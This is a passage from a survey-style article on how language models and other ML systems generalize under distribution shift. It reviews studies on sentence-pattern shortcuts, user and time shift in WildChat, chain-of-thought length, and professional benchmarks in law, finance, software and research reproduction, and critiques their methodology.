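Better models tend to score higher on every test set, and this alone could make scores on different test sets correlate. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved copies of a model during fine-tuning and calculated a version of each copy's effective robustness for each test set. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy is above or below what its ID accuracy predicts. They then measured how these values correlate between pairs of test sets. For example, if copies with 80% ID accuracy usually score 65% on HANS and 60%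 on PAWS, a copy that scores 70% and 55% is 5 points above the prediction on HANS and 5 below it on PAWS. If most copies show this pattern, the correlation is negative, even if both scores rise during training.

The correlations followed no general pattern. Effective robustness on two test sets could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not get stronger with larger models. This suggests that effective robustness on one test set does not reliably predict effective robustness on another.

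However, the study compares copies of one model at different points in training, and the differences between them may be largely noise. In that case, their scores on two test sets would have no stable correlation, even if some models really were more robust than others. The study is therefore better evidence against choosing a version of a model by its score on one new test set than against the existence of general robustness. This concern does not apply to the variation in the raw scores, because a model that scores 96% on familiar pairs and at chance on PAWS has clearly not learned the whole task.

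### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

The word-overlap shortcut is specific to one task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a shortcut that could affect any question put to a language model. If training questions about countries tend to follow the pattern of "Where is Paris located?", that order of parts of speech may be enough to make the model name a country. In their example, a model also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but is meaningless.

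They first planted such links. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements about people, places, organisations and creative works, and gave each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre, its own sentence pattern. Then they tested the models on the same facts with the usual pattern and with one that belonged to another type of fact. These are the results for the versions trained to follow instructions:

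| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

The largest model lost the most, 54 points. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly affected the answers, which suggests that the models made little use of the statement's meaning. But they didn't rely on the usual pattern alone, since accuracy was only 13% to 24% when random words filled it.

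The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral statements in which one thing is merely related to another. "Paris evidently shares an established relationship with" could end in "France", but many other endings would also be correct. The sentence pattern was then the main clue to which fact the statement was about, so a model that relied on it was using its training data sensibly. Showing that a pattern overrides meaning would require a statement with an unfamiliar pattern and only one correct ending.

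The second part of the study tests models without further training, on prompts from two datasets in a public collection for instruction tuning. In one, models judge the sentiment of a short text. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% "in-domain" and 36% "cross-domain", OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

This gap is between prompts whose original wording the model had answered correctly, which the researchers counted as in-domain, and those it had not, which they counted as cross-domain. They split the prompts this way because they didn't know which patterns a model had seen with which data, so the gap doesn't compare familiar and new environments in the usual sense. After a small change of wording, a model will usually do better on prompts it originally got right than on those it got wrong. Some gap would therefore appear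 even if no pattern were tied to any subject, a flaw ImageNet-A shares.

Two further details weaken the result. All of Llama's scores on the sentiment task are multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests that they are based on only a few cases. And OLMo-2-7B, the only model known to have trained on these two datasets, scored 46% in-domain with opposites and 15% with random words. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on sentence patterns should score high on both, so OLMo's scores look more like reliance on particular words.

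Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, and they did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The experiment with planted patterns shows that small models can learn to depend on sentence patterns, but it is still unknown how often large models do so in practice.

### When the users change

A model deployed as an assistant meets new users, and its old users change their habits. Seegmiller and Preum studied this with WildChat, a collection of real prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided 479,000 English conversations in three ways:

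- By time, into 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts.
- By type of user, according to how early people first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent.
- By place, using nine cities and regions, such as Paris, Tokyo and California.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on prompts from one part of the data and the answers OpenAI's models had given. For each of 192 combinations of training and test data, they also trained a comparison model from the same base model on prompts from the test environment. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, so harder prompts cannot explain why one did worse. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

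The table also gives MAUVE scores, which measure how similar two collections of text are, from near 0 for very different collections to 1 for indistinguishable ones. Random samples of WildChat score 0.96 against each other.

| What differs between training and test | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
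| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The "73% average loss" that the paper's abstract gives for its "large performance drops" is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in performance. A slightly worse answer counts as a loss just as a useless one does, so the figures don't show how much worse the answers were.

Prompts from different types of user resemble each other more than prompts from different periods do, yet models lost about twice as often when the type of user changed. The design of the rivals may explain this. For types of user and places, the rival trained only on the test environment. For time, it trained on all periods up to and including the test period. When the test prompts come from the eighth period, only an eighth of the rival's training prompts come from that period, and half come from the first four. A model trained on the first four periods is then compared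 with a very similar model, so a difference of 7 points between losses and wins is not surprising. The results can't show that a change of users matters more than the passage of time.

The results for users and places are lopsided enough to raise another doubt. It would be strange if training on prompts from Paris made a model worse than its rival on nearly every prompt from California, when both started from the same pretrained model. Repeated prompts may be one reason. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that people who send many prompts often reuse a template and change only a few words. They removed exact duplicates, but near-copies could remain in both the rival's training data and the test. The rival would then have been trained on almost the same prompts it was tested on, like a classifier whose training and test pictures show the same raccoon on consecutive days.

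Differences in language may contribute too. The researchers kept only conversations classified as English, but one of their examples from Paris is in French. The closest pair of places they describe, Tokyo and California, fits the general idea that larger shifts do more harm. The pair had a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's prompts, compared with 88% on average.

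These results apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' prompts and then gains a different kind of customer. They provide much less evidence about a large assistant whose makers trained it on data from many users, places and periods.

### Longer chains of reasoning

Recent models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. This could help with a new problem if each step is familiar. For instance, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German could translate English into German in two steps. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) analyze and test this idea in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*.

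An answer that takes $T$ steps can go wrong only if at least one step goes wrong, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for the loss functions used to train language models. If $R_i$ is the expected loss at step $i$ when the earlier steps are correct, $k$ is the number of tokens (word pieces) in a step, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on one token, then

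$$R_{\text{answer}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

The model doesn't need to see a complete problem of the new kind, as long as it does well on the steps. If the steps in the new problem also differ from those in training, the bound gains a term for each step, which measures how much the difference could change the loss.

To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to perform operations on strings of Greek letters, such as reversing a string or doubling each letter. The training sets in the table contain about the same number of steps, and scores are averages over three runs.

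| Training problems | Writes out steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

After training on three-step problems, the model solved 79% of nine-step problems when it wrote out the steps and 5% when it did not. When an operation appeared only in one-step problems during training, the model could still use it in longer ones, with 67% to 87% accuracy on nine-step problems, depending on the operation. Average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when the model did not restate the current string and the remaining operations at every step.

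Even so, the steps in longer problems seem to have been less familiar than those in short ones. If the chance of error at each step were constant, a model that solves 99.3% of three-step problems would solve 0.993³, or about 98%, of nine-step problems. The actual figure was 79.3%. By the same calculation, the model trained on single steps would solve 77%, but it solved 22.3%. So errors per step must have become more common as problems grew longer, perhaps because repeated doubling produced longer strings than the model had seen in training.

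The shifts between training and test problems that Liang and colleagues tried did little harm to accuracy on real school mathematics. They fine-tuned two small models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of worked mathematics problems, and tested them on another collection, GSM8K. With a random sample of training problems, Llama2-7B scored 39.1% and Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.2%. When the training problems were chosen to differ from the test in topic, number of steps or size of the answer, Llama2-7B scored 36.6% to 38.7% and Qwen2.5-3B scored 78.6% to 79.5%.

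These were mild tests, because the researchers describe the two collections as belonging to one family. Qwen2.5-3B also scored 64.4% before any fine-tuning, so it had already learned much of the relevant mathematics in pretraining, and the choice of 30,000 further problems could have only a limited effect. The models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may well handle much longer chains. The analysis also leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many current reasoning models.

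### Has pretraining solved the problem or moved it?

One view is that broad pretraining has largely solved the problem for text. The evidence for this is strongest where the new environment is just another source or topic. In 2020, pretrained models lost less performance than older ones. Models that did better on SQuAD also lost less on Reddit and Amazon text, and choosing mathematics problems on other topics lowered scores by less than 2 points. This may be partly because such environments are no longer new to the models. A model trained on millions of Reddit posts has already seen similar text, just as CLIP has already seen sketches.

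The other view is that pretraining has moved the problem to shifts that are harder to name, such as an unusual sentence structure, a different kind of user or a longer chain of steps. OPT 30B's fall from 96% on SNLI to chance on PAWS supports this view, since both consist of short English sentence pairs and nobody could have predicted the failure from a list of sources. OODSelect's result for CivilComments also supports it, because models with higher ID accuracy did worse on a selection of almost half the OOD comments. Nobody has named that selection, and disagreement about what counts as toxic could explain part of the result.

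The problem seems to have moved rather than disappeared, though it may also have shrunk. Researchers wrote or selected many of the difficult test sets to make models fail, so the scores don't show how often people encounter such cases. The studies with natural shifts have other weaknesses, such as comparisons with competing models that may have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Nearly all the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none tested the strongest models of 2026.

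Repeating the design of Miller and colleagues with current models would help decide between the two views. Researchers could collect passages that people wrote after a model's training ended, from several named sources, and have the same annotators write questions about all of them. They could also record the author and the type of writing, so that a drop in one group could be seen separately from the average. The human scores would again show how much of any drop came from harder passages.

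## Law, finance, software and research work: new jurisdictions, clients and fields

Showing that a model has failed to generalize requires comparing its scores in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, because a low score alone shows only that the task is hard for the model. Suppose a language model answers 40% of a set of questions on German tax law correctly. German law may be unfamiliar to the model, or tax law may be hard everywhere. If the model also scores 40% on equally difficult questions about American tax law, which probably appears far more often in its training data, the problem is tax law. If it scores 70% on those, it has probably failed to generalize to German law.

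### PRBench: difficult questions from 114 countries

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) contains 1,100 questions from 182 professionals, 600 on finance and 500 on law. For each question, an expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to 10, so an answer can lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A second language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted result is a score between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.37 doesn't mean that 37% of the answers were right.

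In November 2025, the best scores on the "hard" subsets were 0.37 for law and 0.39 for finance, compared with 0.50 and 0.51 on all the questions. Scores on the hard subsets were bound to be low because these contain the half of the questions on which the 20 tested models had done worst. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.37 on the hard law questions and about 0.50 on all the law questions, so it must have scored about 0.63 on the other half.

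Some newer models do better. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led the law and finance leaderboards of Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, with scores of 0.62 and 0.60. These scores appear to cover all the questions, because GPT-5 Pro's entry for law matches its 2025 score on the full set. Comparing them with 0.37 and 0.39 would therefore exaggerate the progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.48 in law, about the same as the much older GPT-5.

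Akyürek and colleagues used an automatic classifier to identify the country each question concerns, and found 114 countries and dependencies, with fewer than ten questions each on average. If a model's scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.25, its average over ten questions would have a margin of error of about 0.15. A breakdown by country would therefore reveal only very large differences, though one by region could be more precise.

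With enough questions, a breakdown by country could show that a model does worse on questions about Kenyan law, for example, but not that it does worse because Kenyan law is unfamiliar. One country's questions may be mostly about corporate tax and another's about tenancy, and different professionals wrote the questions and the criteria. Outsiders also don't know how much of each country's law was in the models' training data.

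Comparing two models on the same criteria removes differences between questions, but it still doesn't measure generalization. On one group of criteria about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. Grok-4 is evidently weaker on this topic, but the topic may have been equally familiar to both models.

### Research papers from new fields

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of conditions in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They started from CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) receives the code and data of a published paper and must reproduce specific results. The best agents had reached nearly 100%, so the benchmark could no longer rank them by accuracy.

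Nadgir and colleagues revised CORE-Bench by correcting or removing faulty tasks and adding ten new ones. The revised version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. They also built CORE-Bench OOD, with ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The job is the same in every field, but fields differ in the software they use and in how researchers organise their code.

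They ran 12 agents on both sets. All 12 used Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for running its models as coding agents, and differed in the model, the amount of reasoning or the number of helper agents. The table shows results for six of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and reasoning effort | Original fields, 39 tasks | Different mix of fields, 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 84.6% (70.3–92.8) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
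| GPT-5.2, medium | 94.9% (83.1–98.6) | 100% (83.2–100) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| GPT-5.4, low | 92.3% (79.7–97.3) | 84.2% (62.4–94.5) |
| GPT-5.4, high | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 100% (83.2–100) |

Averaged over all 12 agents, accuracy was 94.0% on the original fields and 90.8% on the new mix. This 3.2-point drop is a 54% increase in the error rate. Eight agents did worse on the new mix and four did better.

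Nadgir and colleagues conclude that saturation carried over to the new fields, because the top five agents there were statistically indistinguishable. This is a finding about whether the benchmark can separate the best agents from each other, which is a different question from whether their accuracy fell. Their test treats two agents with scores $s_1$ and $s_k$ on $n$ tasks as indistinguishable if

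$$s_1 - s_k \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{s_k(1-s_k)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The usual formula divides by $n$, but this one divides by $\sqrt{n}$, so 19 tasks count as about 4.4. An agent that solved 11 of the 19 tasks would be treated as indistinguishable from one that solved them all, whereas with the usual formula it would have to solve 16. A benchmark with few tasks can therefore look saturated even when its agents differ a lot.

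### How little 19 tasks can exclude

GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort solved 38 of the 39 original tasks and 17 of the 19 new ones, a drop of 8 points. Combining the two confidence intervals with Newcombe's method, a standard one, gives a range from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 29. That range includes the 22-point loss at new camera locations in 2018. With extra-high effort, the model solved all 19 new tasks, but the range from the same method still includes a loss of 14 points.

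The next table gives the chance that an agent with an assumed true accuracy in the new fields would still get a high score on 19 tasks.

| True accuracy in the new fields | Chance of solving all 19 | Chance of solving at least 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38% | 93% |
| 90% | 14% | 71% |
| 80% | 1% | 24% |

If an agent fails on 5% of tasks in the original fields and 10% in new ones, its error rate has doubled, as it did in the camera-trap experiment. With a 10% failure rate, it would still solve at least 17 of the 19 tasks 71% of the time. Researchers would need about 435 tasks from each set of fields to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. Testing 12 agents doesn't make up for the small number of tasks, because all of them attempted the same 19.

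The way Nadgir and colleagues chose the tasks may also have raised the scores. After the 12 runs, they examined tasks that agents had failed and removed five of the remaining 24 as faulty. A benchmark shouldn't keep faulty tasks, but a search focused on failures is more likely to find faults that lowered scores than those that raised them.

Physics and engineering are also new only to the benchmark, since the models' training data very probably included code from both fields. The test therefore mainly shows whether developers had tuned their agents to the original tasks. Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 to check ImageNet classifiers for the same problem. The result here is mildly reassuring, because accuracy did not collapse, and a collapse would have been visible even with 19 tasks.

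The software around the model can matter more than the field. On the 39 original tasks, GPT-5.4 with medium effort scored 94.9% with Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. The comparison across fields used only Codex CLI, so it doesn't show whether other programs would perform as well in new fields.

### Code from unseen repositories

WILDS has a software test with many more environments. In its Py150 dataset, a model reads part of a Python file and predicts the next word or symbol. Each environment is a repository, the collection of files that make up one software project. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on files from some repositories, then tested it on other files from the same repositories and on files from new ones.

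The main score is accuracy on the names of classes and methods, which programmers often want a tool to complete. With ordinary training, accuracy was 75.4% in familiar repositories and 67.9% in new ones, which means 30% more errors. Group DRO and CORAL (both 65.9%) and IRM (64.3%) did worse than ordinary training in new repositories.

Part of the gap probably comes from names specific to a project. A model that trained on other files from the project may remember a method name such as `load_invoice_batch`, but a model new to the project can't know the name unless it appears earlier in the file. Current coding agents can search the rest of a project for such names, so the 7.5-point gap is weak evidence of how they would perform on a new project.

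High scores on current programming benchmarks also don't show whether models would do as well on unfamiliar code. Scale Labs lists a score of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long programming tasks from public repositories. Public code may be in a model's training data, but a company's private code usually isn't. Measuring the effect of unfamiliar code would require private tasks of similar difficulty, whether a benchmark's scores are high or low.

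### Borrowers and benefit claimants

Banks and public agencies often make decisions from tables of data, with a row for each person and columns for facts such as income and age. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use such data, including several in medicine. The table lists five of the non-medical tasks, with the drop in accuracy for a well-tuned standard model.

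| What the model predicts | What differs in the test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Like WILDS, TableShift includes only datasets where accuracy drops in the new setting, so it can't show how common such drops are. Even among these datasets, the drops were small in the three tasks that tested models on new regions. They were far larger in the loan and insurance tasks, which tested models on a different group of people.

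A change in the mix of outcomes may explain much of this difference. If 80% of borrowers in the training data repay their loans but only 55% of new borrowers do, a model that predicts repayment for everyone falls from 80% to 55% accuracy, even though it learned nothing about borrowers that could fail to transfer. In TableShift, the four tasks with the largest change in the mix of outcomes also have the four largest drops in accuracy. Across all tasks and models, the correlation between the size of the change and the size of the drop is about 0.7.

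Gardner and colleagues also report that ID and OOD accuracy rise together, with a correlation of 0.81. This is weaker evidence for accuracy on the line than the ImageNet results, because it pools 15 tasks of different difficulty. Every model scores high in both environments on an easy task and low in both on a hard one. The pooled correlation could therefore be positive even if, within each task, the models that did better in the original environment did worse in the new one.

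None of the special training methods consistently beat ordinary training with gradient-boosted decision trees, a common model for tables. Some narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new environments, but mostly by lowering accuracy in the familiar ones.

### Later laws and other languages

In *MultiEURLEX* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2021), a model assigns topics to European Union laws, choosing from 7,390 labels such as "fruit" and "plant product". If a law has five correct labels, the score is the percentage of the model's top five that are correct. The language model BERT scored 74.0 when the researchers divided the laws at random into training and test sets. It scored 48.4 when they trained it on laws from 1958 to 2010 and tested it on laws from 2012 to 2016.

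The 25.6-point difference shows that a random split greatly overestimates performance on future laws. It doesn't measure how badly the model handles unfamiliar text, because the test documents and the mix of labels also differ between the two splits. In the split by date, 371 of the labels in use never occur in the training laws. The mix of labels hardly changes over time when there are only 21 broad topics, so repeating the comparison at that level would help separate the effect of new wording from that of new labels.

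Other legal data have the same problem with random splits. *EUROPA* (2024), a dataset for generating keyphrases from legal documents, reports a score 14.1 points higher with a random split than with a split by date. Such results may not carry over to predicting judgments because, as *ChronosLex* (2024) points out, a change in a court's view of a legal question is more complex than a change in how often a topic keyword is used.

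MultiEURLEX also allows a much cleaner test, because its 5,000 test laws are the same in all 23 languages. The labels, class mix and subject matter stay fixed when the language changes. Chalkidis and colleagues found that fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language erased much of what it had learned about the others. Updating only a small part of the network substantially reduced this effect, as it did for pretrained image models. But every document is EU law, so the benchmark tests transfer to new languages, not to new legal systems.

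### Courts and jurisdictions

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) covers the European Court of Human Rights, the supreme courts of the United States and Switzerland, and Chinese criminal cases. Each jurisdiction has its own task, so scores can't be compared between them. Within each dataset, the researchers compared groups that all occur in training, so *FairLex* tests subpopulation shift.

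For the human rights court, the model had to predict which rights a state had violated. Its macro-F1 was 70.2 for cases against Central and Eastern European states and 48.7 for cases against other states. Only 20% of the training cases were against other states, which could explain the gap. But the class the model did worst on made up 57% of the test cases against other states and 7% of those against Central and Eastern European states, so the class mix may explain it instead.

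In the Swiss data, the model scored 56.9 in public law and 83.4 in penal law. Public law had more training cases than any other area, so a lack of examples can't explain the gap. One suggestion is that Swiss courts decide penal cases more uniformly, which would make the outcomes easier to predict. Group DRO raised the worst group's score from 65.0 to 69.9 when the groups were languages, but lowered it from 56.9 to 52.6 when they were areas of law.

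Comparing jurisdictions directly requires the same task in each. For *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 385 sets of facts and asked what follows from each under the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent.

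Yang and colleagues report that current models often answer correctly but struggle to cite the right legal sources. The matched facts remove one difference between jurisdictions, but all three appear in the training, validation and test sets, so none is held out. Yang and colleagues also kept only questions on which three language models agreed about the answer and the sources, and lawyers then reviewed those questions. This filter favours questions that models find easy, the opposite of how PRBench's hard subsets were chosen.

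*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026) trains models to judge legal answers, mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria, and tests them on American law. One model scored 16.2 points higher on questions about housing statutes and 4.3 points higher on bar exam questions than the same model without the training. The training helped with a new legal system, but these gains don't show how much accuracy the model loses by moving from Victoria to the United States. The type of question also changed along with the country.

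### The four conditions in professional work

The table checks each test against the four conditions that made the camera-trap experiment clean.

| Test | Identifiable environments | Same meaning of labels | Similar class mix | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Countries, identified automatically | Separate criteria for each question | No | Unknown |
| CORE-Bench OOD | Fields, with some overlap | Yes | Type and difficulty of tasks not matched | Unknown, but unlikely |
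| Py150 | Repositories | Yes | No, names differ | Absent from fine-tuning, but perhaps not from pretraining |
| TableShift | Groups of people or regions | Mostly | No, especially where drops are large | Yes |
| MultiEURLEX, by date | Periods | Mostly, but new labels appear | No | Later laws absent from fine-tuning |
| MultiEURLEX, by language | Languages | Yes | Yes | Only from fine-tuning |
| FairLex | Groups of cases | Within each court | No | No |
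| CrossLex | Jurisdictions | Different by design | Matched facts | No |
| Victorian and American law | Jurisdictions | Different law and questions | No | Absent from most of the added training |

None of these tests holds out a law firm or a bank. Confidentiality is one likely reason, since a firm can't freely publish its clients' files. A firm could still run such a test privately by fine-tuning a model on some clients' files and testing it on other clients' files.

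Concept shift is inherent in legal tasks, because the correct answer to a question about a 16-year-old's contract should change with the jurisdiction. Adding the relevant law to the input solves most of this problem, because the same facts under the same written rule should lead to the same answer.

### A legal test that would meet them

Disputes about rental deposits in 40 American states would suit a legal benchmark. Each case would consist of the facts and the state's statute, and the question would be whether the landlord must return the full deposit. One panel of lawyers would answer every case under the same instructions. The researchers would choose cases so that half the answers in each state were "yes", with similar shares of disputes about cleaning, damage and late notice.

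The splits would work as follows:

1. Divide the states at random into five groups of eight.
2. Train five models, each on cases from four of the groups, with the same total number of cases.
3. Test every model on new cases from all 40 states.
4. Keep all cases from one landlord on the same side of the split between training and test cases.
5. Take training and test cases from alternating months, and use a separate set of later cases to measure change over time.

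Five models would then be scored on each state's test cases, one trained without that state and four trained with it. The average of those four is the reference score. Suppose the model trained without Ohio scores 70% on Ohio's cases, and the model trained without Texas scores 70% on Texas's. An ordinary benchmark would report only those two scores. If the reference score for Ohio is 71%, its cases are about as hard for models that trained on the state, so unfamiliarity isn't the reason they are hard. If the reference score for Texas is 85%, training without Texas lowers the score by 15 points.

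This design works when researchers train a model on the cases, but a model pretrained on the web may have already read all 40 statutes. To test such a model, the lawyers could invent a statute, such as one that gives landlords 17 days to return a deposit when most real statutes in the test give 30. A landlord who returns the deposit after 10 days is on time under both rules, and one who returns it after 24 days is late only under the invented rule. A much lower score on cases where the two rules conflict than on cases where they agree would suggest that the model was applying the familiar rule instead of the invented one. Lawyers from outside the panel could answer the same cases to check that the conflicting ones are not simply harder.
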